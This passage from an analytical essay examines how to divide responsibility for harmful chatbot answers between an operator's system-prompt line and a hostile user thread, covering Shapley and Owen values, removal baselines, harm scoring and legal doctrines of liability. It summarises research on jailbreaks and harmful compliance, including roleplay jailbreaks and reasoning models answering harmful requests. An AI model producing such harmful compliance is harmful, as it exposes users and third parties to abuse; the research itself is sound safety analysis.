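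In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (April 2026), Ganguli and Moraffah studied the internal computations of six small Qwen and Llama models. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly identical wording. They then copied hidden states (the numbers a model computes at each token) from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far the next-token prediction moved towards the harmless prediction.

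The last quarter of the prompt had by far the largest effect. Swapping the state of one token there did nearly as much as swapping the whole quarter, but copying a single token's state across the quarter did much less. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that no single token carries the full effect. However, a language model computes its next token from the hidden state at the last position, so a swap there, late in the network, comes close to replacing the prediction itself, regardless of which words in the prompt produced it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where relevant information accumulates in the model than about which components caused the harm. It also measured a shift in one token's probabilities rather than a judged answer.

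Other work suggests that safety judgements depend on the background and the question together. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, wrote 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounded either alarming or innocent, and the question was either harmful or harmless to answer. Across 12 models, answer rates ranged from 17% to 84% for harmful questions with an innocent background, and refusal rates ranged from 5% to 65% for harmless questions with an alarming one.

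So the models often failed to judge the question on its merits. But these rates cover only two of the four combinations, and a model that simply added up how harmful each sentence seemed could produce them. The other two rates would not settle whether the sentences interact either, because Wu and colleagues wrote a separate background for each combination. They had tried pairing ready-made sentences, which would have given a cleaner comparison, but the results were unnatural.

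Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, came closer to the right design. They split each of 147 harmful requests into a topic, a requested operation and a level of detail, and made all eight versions by either keeping each part or neutralising or removing it. They measured how often seven open models called a web tool to fetch a given page. On average, the operation changed this rate by 19 percentage points, the topic by 8 and the level of detail by 7. The operation's effect ranged from −6 points for Mistral-7B to 40 for Llama-3.2-3B.

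Each of these effects is averaged over prompts with and without the other parts, so the same figures could come from parts whose effects add together or from parts that have an effect only in combination. Tool calls are also a poor measure of harm. On the full set of 296 requests, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% but gave a harmful response to 67.2%.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates the interaction between two components, measured on harmful compliance itself, at +35 percentage points across four models, and at −9 when a third component is present. But worst-case errors in the uncertain labels could put the first figure anywhere from −10 to +64, so even its sign is uncertain.

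### A measurement that would decide it

Additive scores seem most reliable for sentences in source documents, when one or two sentences dominate and the analyst works in log-odds. They seem much less reliable for words within a question, for several examples that mislead in the same way, and for some combinations of format and persona. A system prompt combined with a hostile thread could resemble either group. Nobody can tell which from the existing measurements, because the well-controlled ones concern correct answers and the ones on harm are incomplete or too uncertain.

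The missing experiment is simple. To test how the line and the thread interact, an analyst would take about 100 hostile threads, prepare a calm version of each, and run both versions with and without the line. The analyst would then measure the share of final answers that a judge marks as harmful. If the rates were like those in the running example, 1,000 answers to each of the four prompts would reduce the standard error of the interaction to about 1.4 percentage points, compared with an interaction of 6 points. With 100 answers for each thread in each of the four conditions, or 40,000 in all, the analyst could also start to see whether the interaction varies between threads.

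For a prompt like Grok's, with eleven lines and a thread, the analyst could remove each component and each pair of components in turn. That takes 79 prompts, including the full one. It would miss redundancy among three or more components, because removing two would still leave one in place. Adding 13 prompts, one for each component alone and one with no components, would catch most of that redundancy. At 1,000 answers per prompt, the total is 92,000 answers. About three of the 66 pairs would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the analyst would need to retest the largest interactions on a fresh sample.

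The threads should produce harm often enough that the rate can fall as well as rise. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), for example, tests three mechanisms of contamination in all eight combinations, but the four without one particular mechanism all had a rate of 0%, so half of the design gave no information about how the other two interact.

The results should appear both as harmful answers per 100 and in log-odds, and for more than one model, because the effects in Liu's experiment changed sign so easily. The key figure is the size of each interaction relative to the removal scores of its members. In the running example, the interaction is 6 and the removal scores are 9 and 8, so the choice among the four views changes the answer a great deal. If the interaction were only 0.5, almost any of the scores would lead the operator to the same decision.

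## How cutting the prompt, removing text and scoring harm change the result

To measure how a line and a thread interact, researchers must first treat each as one component, choose what the model reads in place of a removed component, and decide how to score harm. These decisions determine the harm function, which is used to calculate all the scores. Changing any one of them can change whether the line or the thread gets the larger share of responsibility.

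### Where one component ends

Suppose the harm needs both the line and the thread, so the Shapley value gives each one half. The line contains two sentences, "Match the tone of the thread" and "This takes priority over the style guide", and the harm needs both. An analyst who scores the sentences separately has three components, each of which gets one third. The line's total rises to two thirds, although the prompt and the model's behaviour have not changed. If the line had nine sentences and the harm needed all of them, its total would be nine tenths.

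Under redundancy, the same cut favours the operator. Suppose the thread alone is enough to cause the harm, and so is the line if both its sentences are present. The line then causes the harm only in the orders where both sentences come before the thread. These are a third of the orders, so the line's total share falls from one half to one third.

In the running example, splitting the line into two sentences that work only together changes the Shapley values of the line and the thread from 6 and 5 to 7 and 4. Dehez and Ferey's weighted rule gives the same 7 and 4 when the operator counts double, but it requires someone to choose that weight openly. Splitting the thread instead, into two posts that work only together, gives the line 5 and the thread 6, which reverses the ranking.

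Removal scores are steadier in one respect, because deleting the whole line prevents 9 harmful answers however many sentences it contains. But deleting either sentence alone also prevents 9, so the two sentence scores add up to 18.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that cutting the input finely enough can turn one attribution method into another. One of their examples is a model that adds two numbers and cubes the sum. When the first number goes from 0 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1, the output rises by 216, and the Shapley value assigns 170 of this to the first number and 46 to the second. If we cut each number into more and more small steps and treat every step as a player, the totals for the two numbers approach 180 and 36, which are the scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path.

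Sarpong and Commey regard the right unit of explanation for language models as an open problem. The unit could be part of a word, a word, a passage or a whole document.

### The Owen value and its groups

One remedy is to fix groups of components in advance, so that cutting a group more finely can't change its total. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a rule of this kind in 1977. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe it as applying the Shapley value in two stages, first between the groups and then within each group. For component i, the *Owen value* is

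ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

m is the number of groups and g is the size of i's group. The first sum runs over every collection T of the other groups, and Q contains all the components in T's groups. The second sum runs over every set K of the other components in i's group.

The formula amounts to averaging over only the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. With two sentences and a thread, four of the six orders keep the sentences together. If the harm needs all three components, whichever comes last completes it. The thread comes last in two of the four orders and each sentence in one, so the thread gets one half and each sentence one quarter, which brings the line's total back to one half. In the running example, the rule restores the line's original 6, with 3 for each sentence, and the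 thread's original 5.

Grouping components can also save computation, because many combinations don't need to be tested. With twelve components in four groups of three, 208 versions of the prompt are needed instead of 4,096.

Grouping the parts of a prompt breaks symmetry, the rule that parts with the same effect get the same score. The two sentences and the thread have the same effect in every combination, but the thread scores twice as much as either sentence. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists two weaker conditions that replace symmetry, one for parts within the same group and one for whole groups. Whoever draws the groups therefore decides which parts with the same effect must get equal scores.

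Sundararajan and Najmi show what can happen when nobody deliberately chooses how to group the inputs. Deep SHAP, a method for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product of three inputs, all equal to 1 and compared with a baseline of 0, the ordinary Shapley value gives each input one third. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives them one quarter, one quarter and one half. If it multiplies the last two first, the first input gets one half and the others get one quarter each. These are the Owen values for two different groupings, and the only reason to prefer either is the order of the arithmetic inside the network.

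People who use the Owen value often choose groups for convenience. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses it to give credit to parts of a generated text, calls the level of segmentation a hyperparameter (a setting the researcher tunes), and lets a heuristic parser form the groups. That may be fine for training a model, but it gives an operator no reason to accept a larger share of responsibility. For images, *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) found that common ways of grouping pixels, such as a regular grid, can split one object or merge unrelated ones, which makes the scores noisy.

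*Shapley Sets* (2023) finds which inputs interact in the function and groups them together. This avoids choosing the groups arbitrarily, but a line and a thread that interact would end up in the same group, so we would be back to scoring their combination.

Grouping text by author seems the most defensible way to divide responsibility, because nobody's share then depends on how many sentences they wrote. But the result still depends on who counts as a separate author. If the harm needs the line and a post from each of two users, the line gets one half when the users are a single group and one third when each user is a separate author. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings aren't directly comparable, so an analyst gains no accuracy by trying several and reporting the most convenient one.

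### What the model reads instead

Deletion works well for a whole line of a system prompt but less well for a single word. Deleting a word shifts the position of everything after it, and the remaining text may have to be tokenized again. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by leaving the token in place and preventing the model from attending to it.

Masking replaces text with filler tokens, so the rest of the prompt keeps its position. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-text token as filler and divides the resulting change in a fixed response's score among the masked tokens. According to the paper, a positive score means only that a token supports the response relative to that filler, and a negative score means only that it opposes the response relative to that filler.

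Whether a filler token can stand for missing text is disputed. Qin and colleagues wrote that their mask token removes a word's meaning without giving the model unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary models that write one token at a time aren't trained to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information, whereas the paper's own model was trained constantly with a mask token. The second argument is more convincing for ordinary chatbots, because a filler they weren't trained on acts as additional text and has its own effect on the output.

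Replacing text with something neutral keeps the prompt natural, but "neutral" is hard to define. Suppose an analyst replaces "match the tone of the thread" with "reply in an even tone". The new line restrains the bot, so the rate without the original line is 0 in a calm thread and 2 in a hostile one, compared with 1 and 3 when the line is simply deleted. The line's removal score rises from 9 to 10 because it now includes the benefit of the replacement, and the Shapley values become 7 and 5.

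A replacement can also keep most of the text and change only its subject. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests with as few changes as possible, so that teaching children to "access and use firearms" became teaching them to "access and use tools". They used the original and rewritten requests to find parts of the model involved in refusals. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the subject, but can't measure what the unchanged words contributed.

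These options all give different harm functions, and the Shapley value is unique only once the analyst has chosen one. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" in practice. Their simplest example is a model with inputs x and y that returns y squared, whatever x is. In the data, x is nearly always 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. In one very rare case, both are 5. The scores for that case depend on how the analyst fills in a missing input.

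| Missing inputs come from | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| cases that match the known input | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| any case, at random | 0 | 22.5 |
| a fixed baseline of x = 1, y = 1 | 0 | 24 |

The first method gives x half the total because learning that x is 5 reveals that y is also 5. This is one side of Kumar and colleagues' catch-22. Sundararajan and Najmi saw it in a model of diabetes progression that was trained on data from 442 patients and used only three of ten measurements. The matching method gave the other seven nonzero scores, while the fixed baseline gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi add that slight random noise in the data would make all ten scores identical, because any single measurement would then identify the patient. Prompts usually have this problem even without added noise. In a log of real conversations, one distinctive sentence may identify a single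 conversation, so matching would give all such sentences about the same score.

They prefer a fixed baseline, partly because it can be chosen to suit the person asking. For someone refused a loan, the baseline can keep the applicant's real age, so that only things the applicant can change receive scores. If we likewise keep the hostile thread in the baseline, the line gets 9 and the thread gets 0. This comparison is right for an operator who can't choose its users, but it clearly doesn't work for dividing blame between the operator and the users.

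### Averaging over plausible alternatives

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by considering every token that could have stood in the same place. If p is the prompt, r the response and μ a position in the prompt, the score is

A = log [ Pr(r | p) / Pr(r | p with the token at μ unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over the whole vocabulary:

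Σ Pr(r | p with token t at μ) × Pr(t at μ | the rest of the prompt)

A language model doesn't directly output the second factor, because it predicts each token only from those before it. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of t given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later prompt tokens given t, then rescale the products so they add up to 1.

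This method keeps the prompt at its original length, doesn't require the analyst to invent a filler, and has no settings to adjust. Implausible alternatives contribute very little to the score. But scoring one token requires running the model on tens of thousands of alternatives or more. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven harmless prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. On four measures of how well scores reflect a model's behaviour, it usually did better than five existing methods or came close to the best of them.

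In one test, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The prompt introduced the text with the word "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, meaning that the answer would have been more likely with other tokens in its place. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a coherent answer.

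The average includes the actual token, which limits how much blame a predictable token can receive. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% likely, its score is at most −log 0.9, or about 0.1, however much the response depends on it. Suppose the response has a probability of 12% with the actual token and 2% with the only plausible alternative. Swapping the tokens has the same effect however likely the actual token was, but the score is 0.09 if the context makes that token 90% likely and 1.39 if the context makes it 10% likely.

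This may help explain why words that the tokenizer splits in two tended to get lower scores in the experiments, since one half can be guessed from the other. It also means that a hostile word in a thoroughly hostile thread will score low, because readers could have guessed it. The method removes one token at a time, so redundancy can hide a cause, as it does with ordinary removal scores.

The method doesn't extend easily to a whole instruction, because nobody can list every possible sentence. An analyst could instead sample a few dozen plausible instructions and average over those, but would then have to decide what makes an instruction plausible.

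The right way to remove text depends on the question. Deleting an operator's line shows what would happen if the operator dropped it, and replacing the thread with a calm one shows what would happen if the users behaved better. Sarpong and Commey argue that scores *should* change with the baseline, and that this is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

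### Which number stands for harm

Shilpika and colleagues, like several others, score the probability of the exact response. This method needs no judge or repeated sampling, but its scores reflect the response's wording as well as its harm. Suppose a bot insults a user by name in a reply that had a 2% chance of appearing word for word. Removing the user's name from the thread cuts that chance to 0.1%, while removing the operator's line cuts it to 1%. Measured by the drop in natural log probability, the name scores 3.0 and the line 0.7. But the bot still gives 12 harmful answers per 100 without the name, using a different form of address, compared with 3 per 100 without the line.

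A judge's rating of a single answer measures harm more directly, but one answer is weak evidence about a model that samples at random. With the full prompt, 88 answers in 100 are harmless, so an analyst who starts from a harmful answer, makes an edit that has no effect and samples once more will get a harmless answer 88% of the time.

Repeated sampling solves that problem but requires many more runs. The llmSHAP tests showed that random variation between runs can also stop Shapley scores from adding up unless the analyst reuses each measurement. The rate also depends on the judge. In the conversation replays described earlier, one judge labeled almost twice as many responses unsafe as the other did.

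Counting all harmful answers as equally bad, as a rate does, can also change the ranking. Suppose a judge scores severity from 0 to 10, and the thread alone produces a few threats while the line alone produces only mild insults.

| Components present | Harmful answers per 100 | Average severity | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the line only | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| the hostile thread only | 3 | 10 | 30 |
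| both | 12 | 4 | 48 |

By total severity, the line scores 12 and the thread 34, where counting harmful answers gave 6 and 5.

Some researchers use the first word of the answer as an easily computed substitute for harm. Yang and colleagues studied this word in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They took the difference between the model's raw scores for opening with "Okay" and with "Sorry", and used Integrated Gradients to divide it among the words of the prompt. For a request for a bomb-making tutorial, "Write", "detailed", "tutorial" and the line break received most of the attribution. The word "bomb" received much less than it did in an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family.

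To measure this across a benchmark of harmful requests, they divided the highest score of any instruction or formatting word by the highest score of any harmful word.

| | Requests the reasoning model refused in the end | Requests it answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, reasoning models | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Ratio, instruction-tuned models | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Average rank of the first harmful word, reasoning models | 4.38 | 3.72 |
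| Average rank of the first harmful word, instruction-tuned models | 5.32 | 5.63 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models put following the instruction ahead of judging its safety. This is a plausible explanation of why the answer begins with "Okay", but a weak explanation of the harm, because the ratio is nearly the same whether the model then refuses or complies. The harmful words also rank slightly *higher* in the reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned ones. Most of the sampled answers opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright" even when they ended in a refusal, so safe and harmful answers share that kind of opening.

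How an answer opens affects how often it is harmful. When Yang and colleagues forced answers to start with "Safety", the share of harmful answers on another benchmark fell from 49% to 20% for one reasoning model and from 37% to 4% for another. But this experiment doesn't show which prompt words led to the harmful answers. Attributing the opening to the prompt doesn't show this either, because it only shows which prompt words influence the opening.

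### Whether agreement would be enough

Depending on the choices described so far, the line's share of the joint effect ranges from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. Every row below is consistent with the same four rates for the original prompt and the versions with parts deleted.

| Choice | Line's share | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| whole components, deletion, number of harmful answers | 55% | line |
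| the line cut into two sentences | 64% | line |
| the thread cut into two posts | 45% | thread |
| the line replaced with "reply in an even tone" | 58% | line |
| severity instead of number | 26% | thread |

If the line came first in every row, we would have more reason to trust the ranking, but not enough, because all the choices could miss the same thing. If the real cause is in a part of the prompt that no version removes, none of the rows will show it. The judges can also all overlook the same kind of harm.

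A useful check would therefore test both agreement and accuracy. Before looking at any scores, the analyst writes down the choices that suit the question. For a line of two sentences and a thread of two posts, these might be four ways of cutting (each component whole or split), three ways of removing (deletion, a fixed neutral text, or a different plausible text in each run) and three harm scores (the harm rate according to each of two judges, and the average severity). The analyst then adds up the pieces of each component and gets 36 rankings of the line against the thread, one for each combination of choices.

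The 36 rankings need only 46 versions of the prompt: the full prompt, plus 15 incomplete combinations for each of the three ways of removing text. The judges can all rate the same answers, so 1,000 answers per version makes 46,000 in total. This may still be too few, because the gap of 1 between the line's 6 and the thread's 5 would have a standard error of about 0.8. Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out causes such as sampling error before reporting that two methods disagree. The analyst should confirm that both methods score the same output and use the same components, compare their baselines, and measure the sampling error against a larger run.

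The analyst can test the accuracy of an attribution by planting a known cause in the prompt. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from text classification in which researchers insert a known shortcut into the data, verify that the model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. With a prompt, the analyst could add an instruction that reliably produces a harmless but easily recognised behaviour, such as ending every answer with a particular word, and score that behaviour instead of harm. The instruction should appear once in one test, in two redundant copies in another, and in two halves that work only together in a third. An irrelevant sentence of similar length should score close to zero in all three. The analyst should drop any combination of choices that fails these tests before looking at the real case.

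If the remaining rankings all put the line first by more than the sampling error, the analyst can reasonably say that the line contributed more than the thread for this model and this prompt. The line's share may still vary a great deal, so the analyst should publish the range. If the rankings conflict, as they do in the table, the analyst should publish the range and the choices that produced each end of it, and should not name either component as the main cause.

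## Whether a causal share is a share of responsibility

Even if the line ranks first however the analyst divides the prompt, removes its parts and scores the harm, that result concerns two pieces of text. Only people can apologise or pay damages, and the people involved here are whoever wrote the line, whoever posted in the thread, and whoever combined the two by letting the bot answer there.

A text's score can be a misleading measure of its author's responsibility. For example, a chatbot's search tool might retrieve a newspaper article that quotes a racist speech to condemn it, and the chatbot might then imitate the speech. Deleting the article would prevent the harmful answer, so the article would get a high removal score, but the journalist did nothing wrong. The engineer who connected the search tool may be more responsible, despite having written none of the text.

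A causal score is therefore at most one of several things to consider when dividing responsibility. Some philosophers doubt that it should count at all, because they don't think one cause can contribute more than another.

### Whether causes contribute by degrees

In *Causal Contribution* (2016), the philosopher Kaiserman answers "yes and no" to whether causation comes in degrees. His thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016), explains the answer with two people who surround a tree by joining hands. Nobody can surround a tree "a lot", but if Alice has longer arms than Bob, she contributes more to the surrounding. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may cause a crash together, and the drunkenness may contribute more.

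To measure a contribution, Kaiserman takes a set of causes that together were just enough for the effect E, and compares how likely the effect was given each of them. The share of cause Cᵢ is

P(E | Cᵢ) / Σ P(E | Cⱼ)

where the sum runs over every cause in the set. In his main example, a company's committee votes unanimously to keep some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, the three other members have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. If each member is as likely as not to vote in favour, the motion passes with probability 87.5% given the chair's support and 62.5% given the support of one ordinary member. Those two people's votes were enough to pass it, and of that causing the chair contributed 58% and the member 42%. Removal scores would be zero for everyone, because the motion would have passed without any one of them.

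Under the formula, the shares depend on how often each part appears in prompts, even when the harm function stays the same. Suppose a bot always gives a harmful answer when the line and a hostile thread are both present, and never does otherwise. The operator includes the line in half of its prompts, and one thread in ten is hostile. The chance of harm is then 10% given the line and 50% given a hostile thread, so the line's share is 10/60, or 17%, and the thread's is 83%. If half the threads were hostile, each share would be 50%.

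Kaiserman accepts that causal shares depend on context, particularly on which facts we treat as fixed. The drunk driver's share of the crash falls if we also count the design of the tyres and the camber of the road as causes. If we treat the line as fixed because it appears in every prompt, the hostile thread becomes the whole cause.

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) uses counts instead of probabilities. It takes the actions that occurred, lists every set of them that was enough for the outcome, and counts the sets in which each action is *critical*, meaning that the rest of the set would not have been enough. An action's share is its count divided by the total for all actions. In the example with a line and two hostile posts, three sets are enough: the line with either post, and the line with both. The line is critical in all three and each post in one, so the shares are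 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley value gives 67%, 17% and 17%.

The result depends on which sets we count. Braham and van Hees imagine five voters who all support a proposal that passes if the first voter supports it or if at least three of the others do. If we count only sets with no superfluous members, the first voter gets 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13, although only the first could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees find this unreasonable, so they count every set in which a vote is critical. The first voter then gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23. They therefore chose between the two measures partly by which gave more acceptable shares.

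In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of her article *More of a Cause?* (2019), the philosopher Sartorio thinks that any choice of how to measure causal contribution is arbitrary. One measure is how close a cause came to being sufficient for the effect, another is how close it came to being necessary, and the two can conflict. In her example, a cook makes a dish from black beans and cilantro. The beans are most of the dish, but any other beans would have done, whereas nothing could have replaced the cilantro. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which ingredient contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

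The same conflict arises with prompts. In the earlier prompt with two copies of an instruction and an unrelated third line, each copy ranks above the third line by sufficiency, because it causes more harm on its own. The third line ranks above each copy by necessity, because deleting it prevents some harm, while deleting one copy prevents none.

The best reply is that two conflicting measures may be measuring different things. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, quote a later paper in which Kaiserman says that no measure is better than another independently of its applications. They respond that we should then stop talking about degrees of causation and use the underlying quantities directly. In the case of their own paper, one author might supply the guiding idea, another spend the most hours on references, and a third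 write most of the words. They argue that each fact matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions, but that asking who did "more causing" adds nothing.

I find this persuasive for prompts, though it isn't an objection to measuring anything.

 

An analyst's report that deleting the line prevents 9 harmful answers is useful to the operator, and calling the 9 a degree of causation wouldn't make it more useful.

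### Two assassins

The conflict matters more when blame depends on it. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* describes two assassins who don't know about each other and shoot the same victim at the same time. In one version, either bullet is enough to kill (redundancy). In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill (joint need). The question is whether each assassin is equally responsible in both versions.

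Bernstein starts from a principle she calls *Proportionality*, that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution. But when two assassins both shoot a victim, she finds good reasons for opposite answers about whether each contributes more if one bullet is enough to kill or if it takes two. If one is enough, each assassin seems to have done the whole job rather than part of it. If it takes two, either assassin could have saved the victim by refusing to shoot, which makes each shot seem to matter more. The measures of causal share also disagree about which case gives each assassin the larger share.

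| Measure | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score, as a fraction of the harm | 1 each | 0 each |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Kaiserman's contribution | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Braham and van Hees's share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value, as a fraction of the harm | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

If responsibility follows causal contribution, it also depends on luck. Neither assassin knows how hardy the victim is. Similarly, the same hostile post may be harmless with one bot, a joint cause with another and redundant with a third, and the user who writes it usually can't see the system prompt to tell which. Someone who thinks blame should depend only on what people intended and could foresee will reject Proportionality for this reason. Bernstein keeps it because she wants to preserve a connection between responsibility and what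 people cause.

Bernstein also argues that the leading theories of causation don't capture the kind of contribution that matters morally. In one of her cases, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for testing, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the button. The scientist transfers far more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible. A defender of Proportionality can reply that the politician's malice explains the difference, and Bernstein grants that it does in part. If so, the principle survives, but the causal measure doesn't account for the difference in responsibility.

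Braham and van Hees defend causal shares but don't equate them with responsibility. They imagine a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stays silent. Each officer has a causal share of one half, but the senior officer is more responsible because that officer had the authority to stop the execution. They also describe a voter who supports a harmful proposal that passes without needing the vote, and who may deserve blame despite contributing nothing. Similarly, an operator who adds a reckless instruction to a prompt may deserve blame even if the instruction happens to have no effect.

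### How courts handle a loss that won't divide

Courts have to decide who pays even when the causes can't be separated. Some losses can be divided. If one company breaks a contract worth £100 and another breaks a contract worth £400, each owes what its own breach cost. But Kaiserman also imagines two companies whose faulty equipment starts two small fires. Each fire would have gone out on its own, but they merge and burn down a house, so neither company burned down a particular part of it.

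The traditional rule for such cases is *joint and several liability*, under which the victim can recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. In most places, whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others. The alternative is *several liability*, under which each wrongdoer owes only its share.

The rules differ most when one wrongdoer can't be made to pay. Suppose the line and the thread together cause a loss of £11,000, and a court divides it £6,000 to £5,000, in proportion to their Shapley values. If the users who wrote the thread are anonymous, several liability leaves the victim £5,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers the full £11,000 from the operator, who must try to find the users.

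*Comparative fault* applies when victims contribute to their own losses. In England, a 1945 Act lets a court reduce the damages by what it thinks "just and equitable" given the victim's share in the responsibility. Judges look at blame as well as causal strength. Kaiserman quotes a judgment that it makes no causal difference whether a person riding on the steps of a dust cart is a careless employee, a boy at play or a youth doing it for a lark, but that the degree of blame may be very different.

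Kaiserman would prefer liability to depend on causal contribution alone, so that a company that contributed 40% to causing the house fire would owe 40% of the damages. The obvious objection is that the homeowner would not be fully compensated if the other company were insolvent. He replies that the purpose of tort law is to correct the wrong that one party did to another, and that helping people with uncompensated losses is the state's responsibility. His reply is consistent, but it depends on a disputed view of what tort law is for. He also allows that, in an imperfect world, keeping the less coherent system might be better overall.

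### The mesothelioma cases

British law on mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in most and possibly all cases, shows how much the shares can change while the facts stay the same. A worker may have breathed asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors can't determine which exposure caused the disease. Under the ordinary rules, the worker might receive no compensation because they couldn't prove which employer's exposure was the cause. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases, relaxed those rules so that each negligent employer could be liable.

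In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how much each of Barker's employers owed in damages. Barker had worked with asbestos for more than one employer and had also been careless with it while self-employed. One employer, Graessers, was insolvent and had no identified insurer, so if liability were not divided, Corus would have had to pay Graessers' share too. *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the judges decided by four votes to one that each employer should pay only a share of the damages, according to its contribution.

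Nobody could divide the disease, so the court had to divide something else. Kramer (2006) explains in *Barker v Corus*, a message to a lawyers' discussion list, that Lord Hoffmann treated the harm as the creation of a *risk* of mesothelioma. A risk can be divided, for instance by how long and how heavily each employer exposed the worker. Lord Rodger, the only judge to dissent on this point, thought the division was inconsistent with *Fairchild*.

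A public outcry followed, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Compensation Act 2006*, and Parliament reversed the result the same year. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes a responsible person liable for "the whole of the damage", jointly and severally with any others. One responsible person can still claim a contribution from another, and a court can still reduce the damages for the victim's own negligence.

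The section covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal extended the *Fairchild* principle to lung cancer from asbestos. Each employer was liable only for its own portion, as the At Work Partnership reports, and the claimant recovered only part of the damages.

So an employer that created a fifth of the risk might owe a fifth of the damages under *Barker*, all of them under the Act, and only a fifth if the disease was lung cancer. The amounts differ because the judges and Parliament disagreed about who should bear the loss when an employer has disappeared or scientists can't identify the cause, not because of any new measurement of asbestos exposure.

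The comparison with prompts is limited because the mesothelioma rules address uncertainty about which exposure caused the disease, and an analyst can remove much of that kind of uncertainty by rerunning the model. But the problem of dividing responsibility remains even when the causes are certain, as with the two merged fires or a harm that needs both the line and the thread.

### Dividing the bill among the wrongdoers

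Ferey and Dehez's argument for the Shapley value applies most naturally after one wrongdoer has compensated the victim and claims a contribution from the rest. The wrongdoers then need a rule for dividing the loss among themselves. Under the Shapley value, their payments add up exactly to the loss, anyone whose conduct made no difference pays nothing, and those whose conduct had equal effects pay equal amounts unless the court adds weights for fault.

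Braham and van Hees doubt that additivity, one of the rule's conditions, makes sense for a single event. Combining two cases creates a new causal structure, and they see no reason why the shares in it should be the sum of the shares in the old ones. Young's theorem avoids this problem by replacing additivity with another condition: if a person's conduct adds at least as much to every combination in one case as it does in another, their share in the first case should not be lower. Courts that try to treat like cases alike could accept this condition more easily than additivity.

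Redundant causes produce a deeper disagreement. Suppose fires from two companies reach the house together, and either alone would have destroyed it. Under the Shapley value, each company owes half. Kaiserman thinks each is liable for the full loss, but that once one has paid, the other owes nothing. His reasons are that no loss is left to repair and that the other company hasn't wronged the one that paid. He admits that this looks unfair, but would leave any punishment to the criminal law. English law is closer to the Shapley value, since a 1978 Act lets anyone liable for some damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage.

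### Causes that were never on the list

Every score described so far divides the harm among the candidates that someone chose to test. xAI's ablations on Grok, for example, compared versions of a prompt. Such a test can't assign any of the harm to the model's training, the decision to deploy it or a missing safeguard, because these are the same for every version and affect all the rates.

Adding them to the list changes the shares a great deal. Suppose that a model with stricter training would have given no harmful answers to any of the four prompts in the running example, and that the company could also have chosen not to launch the bot. If we treat the actual training and the launch as further components, the Shapley values become:

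| Candidates | Line | Thread | Training | Launch | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line and thread | 6 | 5 | | | 1 |
| line, thread and training | 3.5 | 3 | 5.5 | | 0 |
| line, thread, training and launch | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

The thread's score falls from 5 to 2.2, although no user did anything different. If one company wrote the line, trained the model and launched the bot, the company's total rises from 6 to 9.8. Part of that rise comes from listing the company's conduct as three items, just as splitting a line into sentences raises the line's total. Treating everything the company did as one group, as the Owen value does, gives the company 8 and the users 4.

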